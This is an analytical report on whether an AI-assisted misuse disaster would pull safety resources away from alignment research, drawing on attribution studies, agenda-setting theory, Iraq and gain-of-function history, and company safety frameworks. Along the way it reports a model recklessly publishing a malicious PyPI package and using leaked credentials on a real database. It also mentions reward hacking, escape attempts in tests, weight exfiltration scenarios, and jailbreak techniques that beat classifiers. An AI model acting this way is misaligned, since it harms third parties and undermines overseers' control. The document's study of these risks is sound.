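# Would an AI misuse disaster draw safety work away from alignment research?

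## The claim, and what would count as a loss to alignment research

AI companies, governments and charitable funders put money and people into keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Some of this safety work aims to stop people from using AI to hurt others, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's computers. Other work is on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. One worry is that if someone used AI to kill a great many people, safety effort might go into preventing a repeat, leaving too little money and too few people for alignment, which is arguably the harder problem.

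Suppose an attacker uses an AI model to plan and carry out a pathogen attack that kills many people. Investigators recover the attacker's conversations with the model. Some months later, the company that built the model, a government department and a foundation that funds safety research each draw up a safety budget for the next year. Each has to decide how much to spend on stopping the next attacker and how much on other safety work.

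No such disaster has happened. *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, points out that attacks with biological weapons are extremely rare, although the US alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs a year in the biological and biomedical sciences. The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest such attack in modern US history. Any view of how budget meetings would go after an AI misuse disaster therefore has to rest on reasoning and on comparison with other shocks.

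### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse means people using an AI system to do serious harm, with the system doing what they ask. Misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims, or using means, that its developers and users did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans for preventing severe harm, draws nearly the same distinction based on who the adversary is. In misuse the adversary is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI system. The paper's example of misuse is a system that helps a hacker attack critical infrastructure. Its example of misalignment is a system that gives confident answers that survive checking by human overseers, although the system knows they are wrong. The paper counts harm as misalignment only if the system causes it knowingly, in a very broad sense of knowing. Dropping that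 condition is simpler, since in a real case nobody may be able to tell what the system knew.

A case from 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell misuse from misalignment. In September, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of several tests in which its models had attacked real computer systems. In the worst of them, Claude Mythos 5 was told to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The prompt said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model registered an account with PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a real security vendor's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly described all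 this as a simulation. Anthropic concluded that the model had been biased towards continuing when it interpreted the evidence and had pursued its task recklessly, and classed both as misalignment. Someone who saw only the package could easily have thought that a criminal had used an obedient model to produce it.

Misuse can occur even when a model follows instructions perfectly, because the instructions themselves can be harmful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats misuse as amplification, where what a user can do with AI help depends on what the user could do alone, what the model can do, and circumstances such as the available tools and the restrictions on use.

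Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, call a system aligned, to a first approximation, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Nobody can carry out a long plan with a system that won't reliably follow it, so catastrophic deliberate misuse seems to require a system that is fairly well aligned with whoever gives the orders. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make such misuse more likely. Even if they are wrong, solving either problem would not solve the other. For example, a model that refused to help any criminal could still have aims that nobody intended.

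Some disasters would also be hard to classify as either misuse or misalignment because they would involve both. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) off the company's computers.

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue intended aims, and on finding out whether they do. Anthropic's follow-up to the PyPI case contains both. To find out why the model had acted as it did, Anthropic's staff edited the evidence it had seen and re-ran it from chosen points in the record. Clearer evidence that the surroundings were real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior until that evidence became unambiguous, at which point the model stopped. The staff also found weak evidence in the model's internal activity that its statements were sometimes more confident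 than its internal state. In work on improving alignment, they found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's reinforcement learning (training by reward) reduced biased reasoning on a test not used in training.

Alignment effort is hard to measure because people use "alignment" to mean different things. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three ideals. Under "task reliability", a system is aligned if it does what people want it to do. Under "social judiciousness", it is misaligned if its outputs create or worsen undesirable trends in society, including through malicious use by powerful or ill-meaning people. "Takeover avoidance" concerns systems that optimise for undesirable effects in the real world. These ideals can conflict. Training a model to make fewer factual errors serves the first two, but researchers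 worried about takeover may object that it makes a dangerous system more competent. The choice of definition can also hide a shift in effort. If a company moved ten researchers from studying deception in models to blocking questions about pathogens, a count based on social judiciousness could show no change in alignment work.

Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is the hardest item to classify. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe how companies use the same family of feedback methods to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and being harmless includes declining dangerous requests even when the user insists. The techniques come from alignment research, but the purpose is to stop people from misusing the model. Sorting by purpose therefore puts refusal training with the defences against misuse. This roughly matches Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap,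 which lists security, safeguards, alignment and policy as separate areas. Safeguards prevent dangerous use of the company's models, while alignment concerns models that might cause harm autonomously. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) summarises it, also separates malicious use from possible loss of control, which it lists under malfunctions.

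Some writers define "misuse" more broadly. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* includes reckless deployment, as well as wars or dictatorships that people bring about with well-aligned AI. Those are serious possibilities, but a company's filters and refusals would do little to prevent most of them, and the imagined attack would not bring them to mind.

### What companies do about misuse

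Most of the work goes into four kinds of defence. One is refusal training, in which the developer changes the model's own behaviour. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example. When asked to write a working attack on a published software flaw, the ordinary version of GPT-5.5 declines and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks whether a system runs the vulnerable version. The weakness of refusal training is the jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that the model gives help it was trained to refuse.

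A classifier is a separate detector that reads a model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and flags or blocks dangerous content, without changing the model's own aims. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic built to guard against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company's earlier system examined questions and answers separately, and testers got past it by splitting a forbidden question into fragments scattered through computer code, or by having the model answer in riddles. The newer system judges each answer together with the question that prompted it. A detector that needs very little computation, because it reuses calculations the model has already made, screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second detector that needs more. The system refuses 0.05% of real traffic.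 In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found a single jailbreak that got answers to all eight test questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's.

Access controls are rules on who may use a model or a capability. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme checks the identity of people who defend computer networks, and the model then refuses fewer of their requests. In the company's demonstration, the model gives a vetted defender the attack code above for use in an authorised setting, but declines to run it against a live target. A smaller group, under stronger verification, can do this with a more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

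The last defence is protection against theft, because anyone who holds a model's weights can run it without the company's filters and train the refusals away. When Anthropic tightened its protections in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorise access to the weights. It also began to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. Because a large model's weights take up a lot of space, this limit would make stealing them slower and more likely to set off an alarm.

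### The claim, link by link

The worry about alignment research runs together five things that would have to happen:

1. People blame the harm on misuse, that is, on the attacker and on the help the attacker got.
2. Attention follows the blame, inside AI companies and outside them.
3. Companies, funders and governments buy misuse defences in response.
4. Alignment research loses effort as a result.
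5. The lost work mattered.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Investigators might never establish that AI played a part, or they might find that the model went well beyond what the attacker asked, and misalignment could get the blame. Attention might go to the state or movement behind the attack rather than the AI company. A government that did focus on AI might stop the most advanced training runs or spend its money on vaccines, and neither is a misuse defence in the sense above. A company might fund the defences with new money and staff them with engineers from its product teams.

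The fifth link can fail even if every budget shifts exactly as feared. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) takes the position in its title, and its ethics statement calls for scrutiny of the assumptions behind alignment research and of the opportunities lost by pursuing particular approaches. If that position is right, some of the work an attack displaced would have done little for safety. Even if the work was good, the shift could still be correct if a second attack had become the more urgent danger.

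Chains of claims like this are less likely to hold than they seem. If each link had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would hold about a third of the time (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). The 80% is invented, and the links are really matters of degree, so the calculation is only a reason to examine each link separately. Evidence for one link may also not support the next. If a company announced a better bioweapons filter after an attack, that would be good evidence for the third link but not for the fourth, unless we also knew who had built the filter and what they had been doing before.

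### Share loss and absolute loss

"Alignment research loses effort" could mean that it gets a smaller fraction of safety effort (a share loss) or that it gets less effort than before (an absolute loss). One can happen without the other when total safety effort changes, as it very likely would after a disaster.

Write E for total safety effort in the year before the attack and s for alignment's share of it, so that alignment gets sE. After the attack the total is g times as large, and alignment's share is s′. Alignment now gets s′ × gE. Dividing the new figure by the old one gives the factor by which alignment effort has changed:

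g × s′/s

Alignment effort falls only if this factor is below 1, which is to say only if g is less than s/s′.

In an invented example, safety effort totals 100 units before the attack, and half of it goes to alignment. Afterwards the total rises to 130 units and alignment's share drops to 30%.

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total safety effort | 100 | 130 |
| Alignment's share | 50% | 30% |
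| Alignment effort | 50 | 39 |
| All other safety effort | 50 | 91 |

Here g is 1.3 and s/s′ is 50/30, or about 1.67. The total grew by 30%, but it would have had to grow by two thirds, to about 167, for alignment to keep its 50 units at the lower share. With a total of 130, alignment would have kept its 50 units if its share had fallen only to about 38%.

At the break-even point, alignment keeps all its people and money but gets none of the new ones, so its effort stays the same while its share falls to s/g. Any surge of new money for misuse defences therefore lowers alignment's share, even if no researcher leaves alignment. Such surges do happen. US spending on biodefence research, for example, grew many times over after the 2001 anthrax letters. An absolute loss requires moving existing people or money out of alignment. In the example, other safety work received all 30 of the new units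 and 11 of alignment's old ones.

The third comparison is between the effort alignment receives after the attack and what it would have received without the attack. If that effort would have risen from 50 to 60 but instead stayed at 50, alignment lost 10 units because of the attack, even though comparing the budgets before and after would show no absolute loss. The claim depends on this comparison, which is the hardest to make because nobody observes the year without the attack. The 10-unit figure slightly overstates the loss, because it leaves out the part of misuse-defence work that also advances alignment (the transfer fraction).

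Money may be the wrong measure of E. A company can raise its safety budget by 30% in a few months, but it cannot add experienced researchers that quickly. If the number of suitable people is fixed for the time being, g is 1 and every share loss is an absolute loss. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. In that account the move mainly set back products and the training of new models, so a shortage of people need not mean that alignment teams lose staff. Computing power can also run short. Cunningham and colleagues report that the previous generation of classifiers added 23%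 to computing costs, and chips that screen traffic are not available for experiments. A chief executive who spends the spring answering questions about an attack also has less time for anything else, though that loss is even harder to measure. The shortage of researchers may ease, since AI systems have begun to do some of this research. In August 2026 Anthropic reported encouraging results from having Claude devise methods for correcting alignment failures, but noted that the failures were narrower than those in real products and that its tests were only stand-ins for real-world misalignment. If that work matures, computing power and people to check the results may become the tighter limits.

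Alignment may also need more effort each year just to stay level. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to become harder as the gap widens between what a system can do and what its overseer can do. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic had trouble screening the exercises on which it trains its models. It screens them because exercises that a model can pass by cheating tend to produce misaligned behaviour, and it had improved the screening with each new generation of models. By the spring it was producing exercises faster than it could vet them, even though the effort put into screening had grown. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the exercises then in use. Let n be the factor by which the need for alignment work grows over the year. Alignment keeps up only if g × s′/s is at least n. If the need in the invented example grew by a fifth, alignment would require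 60 units instead of 50, and at a 30% share total safety effort would have to double, from 100 to 200. No one has measured n, and people who disagree about how hard alignment is will disagree about n too.

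## How a disaster comes to be blamed on misuse

Whether an AI-assisted attack changes anyone's safety budget depends first on what people think went wrong. They might blame the attacker, the model, the company that released it, or something unrelated to AI, such as a water company's old software. Voters may also disagree with the officials and executives who set the budgets.

### Who gets the blame

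The closest evidence comes from experiments about a much smaller crime. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes how British and American participants responded to a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts and people lose money. Just over 50 people read each of three versions, which differed in how much the user and the system had each decided. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how much blame the user and the system each deserved.

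| What the user asked for | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make money by hacking bank accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Make money (the system chose hacking) | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Neither (the system decided to seek money for the influence it would bring, and chose hacking) | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The version with the order to hack is misuse, and the other two are misalignment. The participants were not given these definitions, but they made about the same distinction. So if the public heard that a terrorist had asked a model for a weapon recipe and the model had supplied it, most of the blame would probably fall on the terrorist.

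A real attack might not match any of these versions. Only the user who named the method had a criminal aim, but a real attacker might tell an AI agent to kill as many people as possible and let it choose the method. The ratings did not have to add up to 100, so people could blame both the user and the system heavily.

A further study included the company that made the system. In its scenario, the developer's own tests had shown before release that the system could attack banks, and the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors. Participants judged the developer about as much a cause of the losses as the user who ordered the hack, and better able to foresee them, but they still blamed the user more. A company like this has a strong reason to show that it will not give criminals such an ability again, so it could spend money on preventing misuse even when people blame the user more.

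These participants were reacting to a made-up story about stolen money, and people might react differently to deaths on a large scale. Polling is even less helpful. In Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (2026), 12% of 1,000 US adults said the platform that carries harmful AI-made political content bears the most responsibility for it. But a website that hosts a fake video is in a very different position from a company whose model explained how to grow a pathogen.

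### Finding out that AI played a part

Carro and Lagnado told their participants exactly what each party had done. After a real attack, investigators would have to find this out, and they might fail. People who work on AI policy have thought about this problem because many of them hope for a "warning shot", a harmful or alarming event, short of the worst case, that prompts preventive action. In 2026, supporters of an immediate halt to frontier AI development set out eight conditions that such an event has to meet. They use these conditions to argue against waiting for a disaster to persuade everyone else. The table lists the conditions and outlines how well two kinds of disaster meet them.

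| Condition | Pandemic caused with AI help | Cyber attack on infrastructure with AI help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likely: the event has to happen | Plausible, since safeguards are imperfect and freely downloadable models keep improving | Plausible, though defenders might use AI to fix the weaknesses first |
| Timely: it comes while prevention is still possible | Doubtful, because a severe pandemic could overwhelm governments while AI development carried on | Plausible, because comparable attacks have already happened |
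| Visceral: it makes an impression | Yes | Yes, if it interrupts a service people rely on |
| Sudden: the harm arrives within a short time | Yes | Doubtful, if attacks get worse little by little |
| Unexpected: it falls outside what people thought plausible | Yes | Doubtful, unless the damage or AI's contribution is unusually large |
| Attribution: people see AI as a cause | Doubtful | Probable |
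| Backlash: people turn against further AI development | Doubtful | Unlikely at first, possible if the disruption goes on |
| Response available: a worked-out policy has well-placed advocates | Not assessed | Not assessed |

The last row has no verdicts because it depends on what advocates have prepared, much more than on the type of disaster.

The main obstacle to blaming a pandemic on AI misuse is attribution. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza began. Even if investigators proved that someone had built and released a pathogen, its genome might not show that an AI system had helped. The best evidence would be the AI company's records. But a company may keep only the conversations that its filters flagged as dangerous, and filters that failed to stop the attacker may have failed to flag the conversation too. The company might also prefer not to disclose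 what it found. A careful attacker could spread the questions over several accounts and several companies' models, or run a downloaded model on a private computer and leave no records with any company.

In the imagined attack at the start of this report, investigators recovered the attacker's conversations. Without them, AI's part might never have come out. The attack would then not have served as a warning shot, and AI companies would have had little reason to rearrange their safety work. The difficulty of attribution therefore weakens the claim that a misuse disaster would draw safety work away from alignment research as much as it weakens hopes of a halt.

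AI's part in a cyber attack should be easier to show. The attacker's code may change faster than any person could write it, or the company running the model may detect the attack, as Anthropic did in 2025. It is less certain that the public would care. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. The attack was impressive, but few people outside the security profession remember it. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries petrol to the southeastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the operator shut it down, and the resulting queues and panic buying led the White House to step in.

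If a hostile state used AI to attack infrastructure during a wider crisis, people would focus on the enemy and the war rather than blame the disaster on AI misuse.

Both kinds of disaster also increase demand for AI. Hospitals and drug companies would use it to fight a pandemic, and network defenders would use it against the next intrusion. Supporters of a halt would not want this. It could help or hurt alignment research, since more AI development brings in money but also makes the systems harder to supervise.

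### From blame to a remedy

Even if people establish that a criminal used an AI model, they still have to choose a remedy. The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls an event that can force an issue onto the agenda a potential focusing event. It is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, the harm falls on a particular place or group, and officials learn of it at about the same time as the public. Such an event draws attention to a problem but doesn't settle what the problem is. Advocates then compete to explain the event, which *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* describes as capturing its meaning. The theory predicts that the remedy will fit the explanation that wins.

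John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains where remedies come from by separating three streams of activity in government: people recognise problems, specialists develop proposals, and the political mood and the people in power change. Policy changes when the three come together in what Kingdon calls a policy window, which is usually short. By then it is too late to invent a solution, so successful advocates "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand", as Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes him. Often they have been promoting the solution for years and need a problem to attach it to. In an extract on the University of Utah page *Garbage Can*, Kingdon remarks that people may put forward solutions to keep their jobs or expand their units.

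Applied to AI, this favours remedies that are already available, such as classifiers and identity checks. It is easy to explain how a better filter would have stopped the attacker, but much harder to explain how research on whether a model conceals its aims would have done so. Other proposals are also ready, though, including laws on testing and licensing and plans for halting AI development.

Research on how people judge risk suggests two possible reactions to an AI-assisted attack. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the early 1970s that people judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. After an attack, people can picture another like it far more easily than a catastrophe that has never happened, so we would expect them to favour defences against a repeat. But Paul Slovic argued in the 1980s that an accident in an unfamiliar technology can cause alarm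 far beyond its direct harm, because people take it as a sign of worse to come. The Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979 killed nobody at the time but brought the whole American nuclear industry under suspicion. If people saw an AI-assisted attack in that way, the reaction could extend well beyond filters to the training of powerful models in general.

The money might also go to cleaning up. Deegan, in *Extreme Event Agenda Setting and Decision Making*, notes that policy after extreme events often concentrates on response and relief rather than on preventing or preparing for the next one. Spending on treating the sick and repairing the grid would leave the split between misuse work and alignment work much as it was.

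### The "wrong hands" argument

*Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), imagines a terrorist who uses AI to make a bioweapon that kills a large part of the population. AI companies might respond that the real danger was always AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had used a jailbreak, they might say that the model was too dumb to notice the trick, and that the solution is a more intelligent model that better understands its situation. The supplement acknowledges that this may be too cynical.

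Yudkowsky and Soares make an argument that does not depend on anyone's bad faith. An AI system capable of killing everyone would not reveal itself with a clumsy early attempt, so any disaster that leaves survivors to learn from it will come from a weaker system. People can more easily explain such a disaster without mentioning superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that models have already cheated on tasks and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and that most people paid little attention. If they are right, people will tend to see the disasters they take seriously as crimes or accidents, and to treat evidence of misalignment as a curiosity.

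This argument explains why a survivable disaster would be poor evidence about superintelligence, but a weaker system can still have aims nobody intended and do serious damage pursuing them. Such a disaster could draw attention to misalignment even if nobody believed in superintelligence. Carro and Lagnado's participants readily blamed a system that had merely chosen a bad way to make money.

The framework and the supplement are both about whether a disaster would halt AI development, not about research budgets. Two more steps are needed to conclude that a disaster would draw safety work away from alignment research. The first is that the response would consist of misuse defences. However, both replies that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine companies giving are calls for more capable AI. Building it would hurt alignment research by making its task bigger, without moving any researchers to work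 on filters. The second step is that alignment research would lose effort to misuse defences, and neither text offers evidence for this. A halt could also be bad for alignment research if a company that could no longer train new models laid off the people who study them.

### Gain-of-function research after COVID-19

In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares support their low expectations with the history of gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter viruses in ways that can make them deadlier or more transmissible. Some biosecurity experts had long feared that a laboratory accident would start a pandemic. COVID-19, which caused between 15 million and 35 million extra deaths, may have started with such an accident. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance that it did should have been enough to get the riskiest experiments banned. They write that in August 2025 the research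 was still continuing around the world, largely unrestricted.

The record in the United States is more mixed, as Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* recounts. Florida passed a law against such research in 2023. In May 2024 the Biden administration announced a policy that would send more kinds of experiment to outside review. That September a Senate committee approved a bill, with 14 of its 15 members in support, that would create an independent board and require its consent before risky research could get federal money. There was still no federal ban at the end of 2024, though the supplement notes that in 2025 the government seemed inclined to stop funding the work. The pandemic led to tighter rules, slowly and amid bitter argument, but not to a ban proportionate to the number of deaths.

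Much smaller events had produced a faster response ten years earlier. In June 2014 a laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) potentially exposed dozens of its staff to anthrax. In July, forgotten vials of smallpox virus turned up in a government storage room, and news broke that the CDC had shipped a dangerous flu virus by mistake. None of these accidents killed anyone or involved making a virus more dangerous. But critics of gain-of-function research, including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, held a meeting that month, and reporters soon began contacting them. Hundreds of scientists signed the meeting's statement, which asked for an assessment of risks and benefits. Within months the Obama administration had stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function studies of influenza and certain coronaviruses, a pause that lasted until 2017.

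The two episodes differ most in how clear the cause was. Nobody disputed that the CDC had made mistakes, but the origin of COVID-19 became a partisan dispute, and many virologists think a natural origin is more likely. The 2014 accidents also fit Kingdon's account closely, because lapses in storage and shipping led to limits on a kind of experiment that a prepared group already opposed. An AI-assisted pandemic with a disputed cause would probably go the way of COVID-19. Governments might argue for years, and AI companies might change little.

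COVID-19 also casts doubt on the idea that attention leads to spending. After millions of deaths, governments spent surprisingly little on mask stockpiles, wastewater monitoring and cleaner indoor air, which could have given much better protection against the next pandemic. But biodefence spending surged after the anthrax letters, so governments may respond more to deliberate attacks than to disease. *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* (2025) reports a similar suggestion, that people react to disease quite differently from other threats, though its source for this is a conversation.

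### Iraq after September 11

Yudkowsky and Soares use Iraq to show that a shock can also lead to drastic action against something that didn't cause it. Terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan organised the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the United States responded in part by toppling the largely unrelated government of Iraq, which some American officials had wanted to do for years. The supplement suggests that politicians might likewise use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, if enough of them were ready beforehand.

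*The Iraq War and Agenda Setting* (Mazarr, 2007) uses Kingdon's theory to trace the preparation for the war. In February 1998, foreign-policy specialists urged President Clinton in a letter to remove Saddam Hussein. The signatories included Donald Rumsfeld and Paul Wolfowitz, who would run the Defense Department under President Bush. Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act that October, with $97 million in military aid for Iraqi opposition groups, but it had little effect. After Bush took office in 2001, the officials responsible still could not agree on a policy. Within hours of the September 11 attacks, Rumsfeld was wondering aloud whether to strike Saddam Hussein as well as Osama bin Laden. Four days later, Wolfowitz argued at Camp David that Iraq would be an easier target than the Taliban, the rulers of Afghanistan. On September 17, Bush signed an order for war in Afghanistan that also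 asked for plans for a war in Iraq. The invasion of Iraq began in March 2003.

An extreme AI attack that everyone blames on misuse could still empower the people most worried about misaligned AI taking over, according to *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy*. September 11 made one faction's general outlook seem right, and that faction got an invasion of Iraq, which went far beyond a response to the attacks. The public had not been asking for an invasion. Gershkoff and Kushner (2005), in *Shaping Public Opinion*, attribute the high public support for the war to the administration's success in presenting it as part of the war on terror.

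Historians disagree about why the United States invaded Iraq, and how encouraging this is for alignment research depends partly on who is right. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023) divides them into two schools. One holds that the administration mainly feared that Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction would reach terrorists. On that view, the September 11 attacks made officials worry about a worse attack that hadn't happened, and an AI-assisted attack might similarly make officials worry about systems that escape control. The other school holds that the administration wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. On that view, the attacks mostly gave officials an opportunity to pursue that aim, and the decision to invade depended on who held office. Mazarr thinks Bush might have received starkly different advice if a few posts had gone to other people.

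The order of events is less encouraging, because the United States went after al-Qaeda and the Taliban first and took another eighteen months to invade Iraq. If AI policy followed the same course, companies and governments would strengthen misuse defences immediately and turn only later to people with wider plans. By then, alignment researchers might already have changed jobs. The wider plans would also have to include alignment research, and a campaign to restrict powerful models might not.

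Successfully using a crisis to push through a policy can also backfire. Iraq turned out to have no active weapons programmes, the occupation went badly, and the war hurt politicians who had backed it and helped those who had opposed it, such as Barack Obama. If people worried about misalignment used a misuse disaster to push through restrictions that then failed, they could find it harder to get support for alignment research than before the disaster.

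## How AI companies turn misuse risk into required work

A company whose model had helped an attacker would already have people working on misuse, and rules that hold back new models until that work is done. Any loss to alignment research would depend on how the company divided its effort before the attack and what those rules required afterwards.

### How companies divide their safety effort

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not publish figures that split their safety effort between misuse and alignment. The closest thing to one is a promise OpenAI made in a statement for the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. The company said it planned to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by June of that year to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It also announced a separate team, Preparedness, to track severe risks from its models, mainly from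 misuse, but did not say how much computing power that team would get. OpenAI broke up the alignment team in May 2024, and people who knew the team's work told Fortune that it had never received anything close to the promised share.

Counting the members of each team is no more reliable. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which OpenAI denied. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes as undisputed that senior staff in existing teams have separate responsibility for biology and for cyber attacks. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Someone counting by team name could have concluded that misuse work had collapsed when the same people were still doing it.

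Job advertisements show which skills a company wants, but they leave out people it moves internally, such as the product engineers Anthropic transferred in April 2026. Counting a company's papers by subject would probably overstate how much of its safety work is alignment research, because a team that improves a filter has good reason not to publish details that attackers could use.

Companies publish some figures for computing power, but only for particular safeguards. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Anthropic's earlier classifiers added 23.7%. These figures cover different kinds of safeguards, since OpenAI's monitors check for models that break rules during training and testing, while Anthropic's classifiers check for dangerous requests from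 users. Neither number is a share of the company's total computing power.

Outsiders therefore can't tell which kind of work gets more resources. But they can read the rules on when safety work must be finished, which give a better idea of the pressure on staff.

### From a test result to a delayed release

A safety framework is a company's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies. Eight of the companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, set conditions for halting development.

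The process starts with tests. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, staff set an alert threshold below the level they consider dangerous, so that they have time to respond before a model reaches it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) says some tests can rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score doesn't prove the model has it. Staff then consult expert testers and outside specialists.

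If the company decides that the model has crossed the threshold, or might have, safeguards become mandatory. Staff build them, try to break them and write up the remaining risk. For its more serious thresholds, Google also wants a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. Someone then has to approve the release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership makes this decision and can accept or reject the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group, while a board committee provides oversight. A release gate is a condition of this kind, which a company must meet before it trains a model further, uses it internally or releases it.

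Anthropic's best-known gate took effect in May 2025. The company ranked its protections by AI Safety Level (ASL) and had released all its earlier models under ASL-2. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time allowed it to release a new model only if the model was still far enough below the next threshold or the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. The threshold for weapons was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic's tests did not establish that its new model, Claude Opus 4, could do this. But the model's knowledge had improved enough over its predecessors' that the company could no longer rule it out, and Anthropic released it on May 22 with the ASL-3 safeguards in place.

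Anthropic had already finished much of the engineering. It published its first constitutional classifiers in early 2025, months before the tests on Opus 4 made them compulsory. If it had waited for the test results to start this work, it would have had to delay the model.

Anthropic may also have changed its rules because the ASL-3 security standard was about to become binding. On May 14, eight days before the release, it issued a new version of its policy that narrowed the standard to exclude employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process model weights. Zach Stein-Perlman, who grades AI companies' safety practices on the website AI Lab Watch, presumed that Anthropic could not meet the old standard.

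OpenAI reached the same point two months later with ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer for the user. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI does not release a model rated "High" until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. A model is rated High for biology if, roughly, it gives novices with basic training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI had no definite evidence that the agent could give this much help, but rated it High as a precaution. The company trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests. It also added a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology and a slower reasoning model to check whether they were dangerous.

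A model that reaches "Critical", OpenAI's higher rating, needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. A model qualifies in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded from tests and expert opinion that it could not rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity for its coming model, Astra.

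So Anthropic and OpenAI both expanded their misuse defences without a disaster, and without proof that their models were dangerous.

### How a constitutional classifier works

Anthropic responded to its biology gate mainly with the constitutional classifier. Staff first write a constitution, which here means a list of the kinds of content the classifier should allow or block. A language model uses the list to write large numbers of sample exchanges, some harmless and some dangerous. Software then translates the samples into other languages and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier also learns from disguised requests. Engineers train the classifier on these labelled examples to estimate how likely a new exchange is to be dangerous. If a new threat emerges, they can add it to the list and generate new examples, which is much quicker than waiting to collect real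 ones.

The company must also choose the score at which the system blocks an exchange. A lower cut-off stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic's first prototype withstood an estimated 3,000 hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on every forbidden question, but it refused too many ordinary requests to be usable. A later version, tuned for practical use, raised refusals of real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed by 23.7%, but it was easier to beat. In a public contest in February 2025, four participants got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

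The newest version, the two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues described in 2026, would refuse about 500 exchanges in a million, compared with 3,800 extra refusals under the 2025 system. A lightweight detector does most of the screening, so the system uses about a fortieth of the computing power Anthropic would need to run a single large classifier on every exchange. Testers did not find a universal jailbreak for it.

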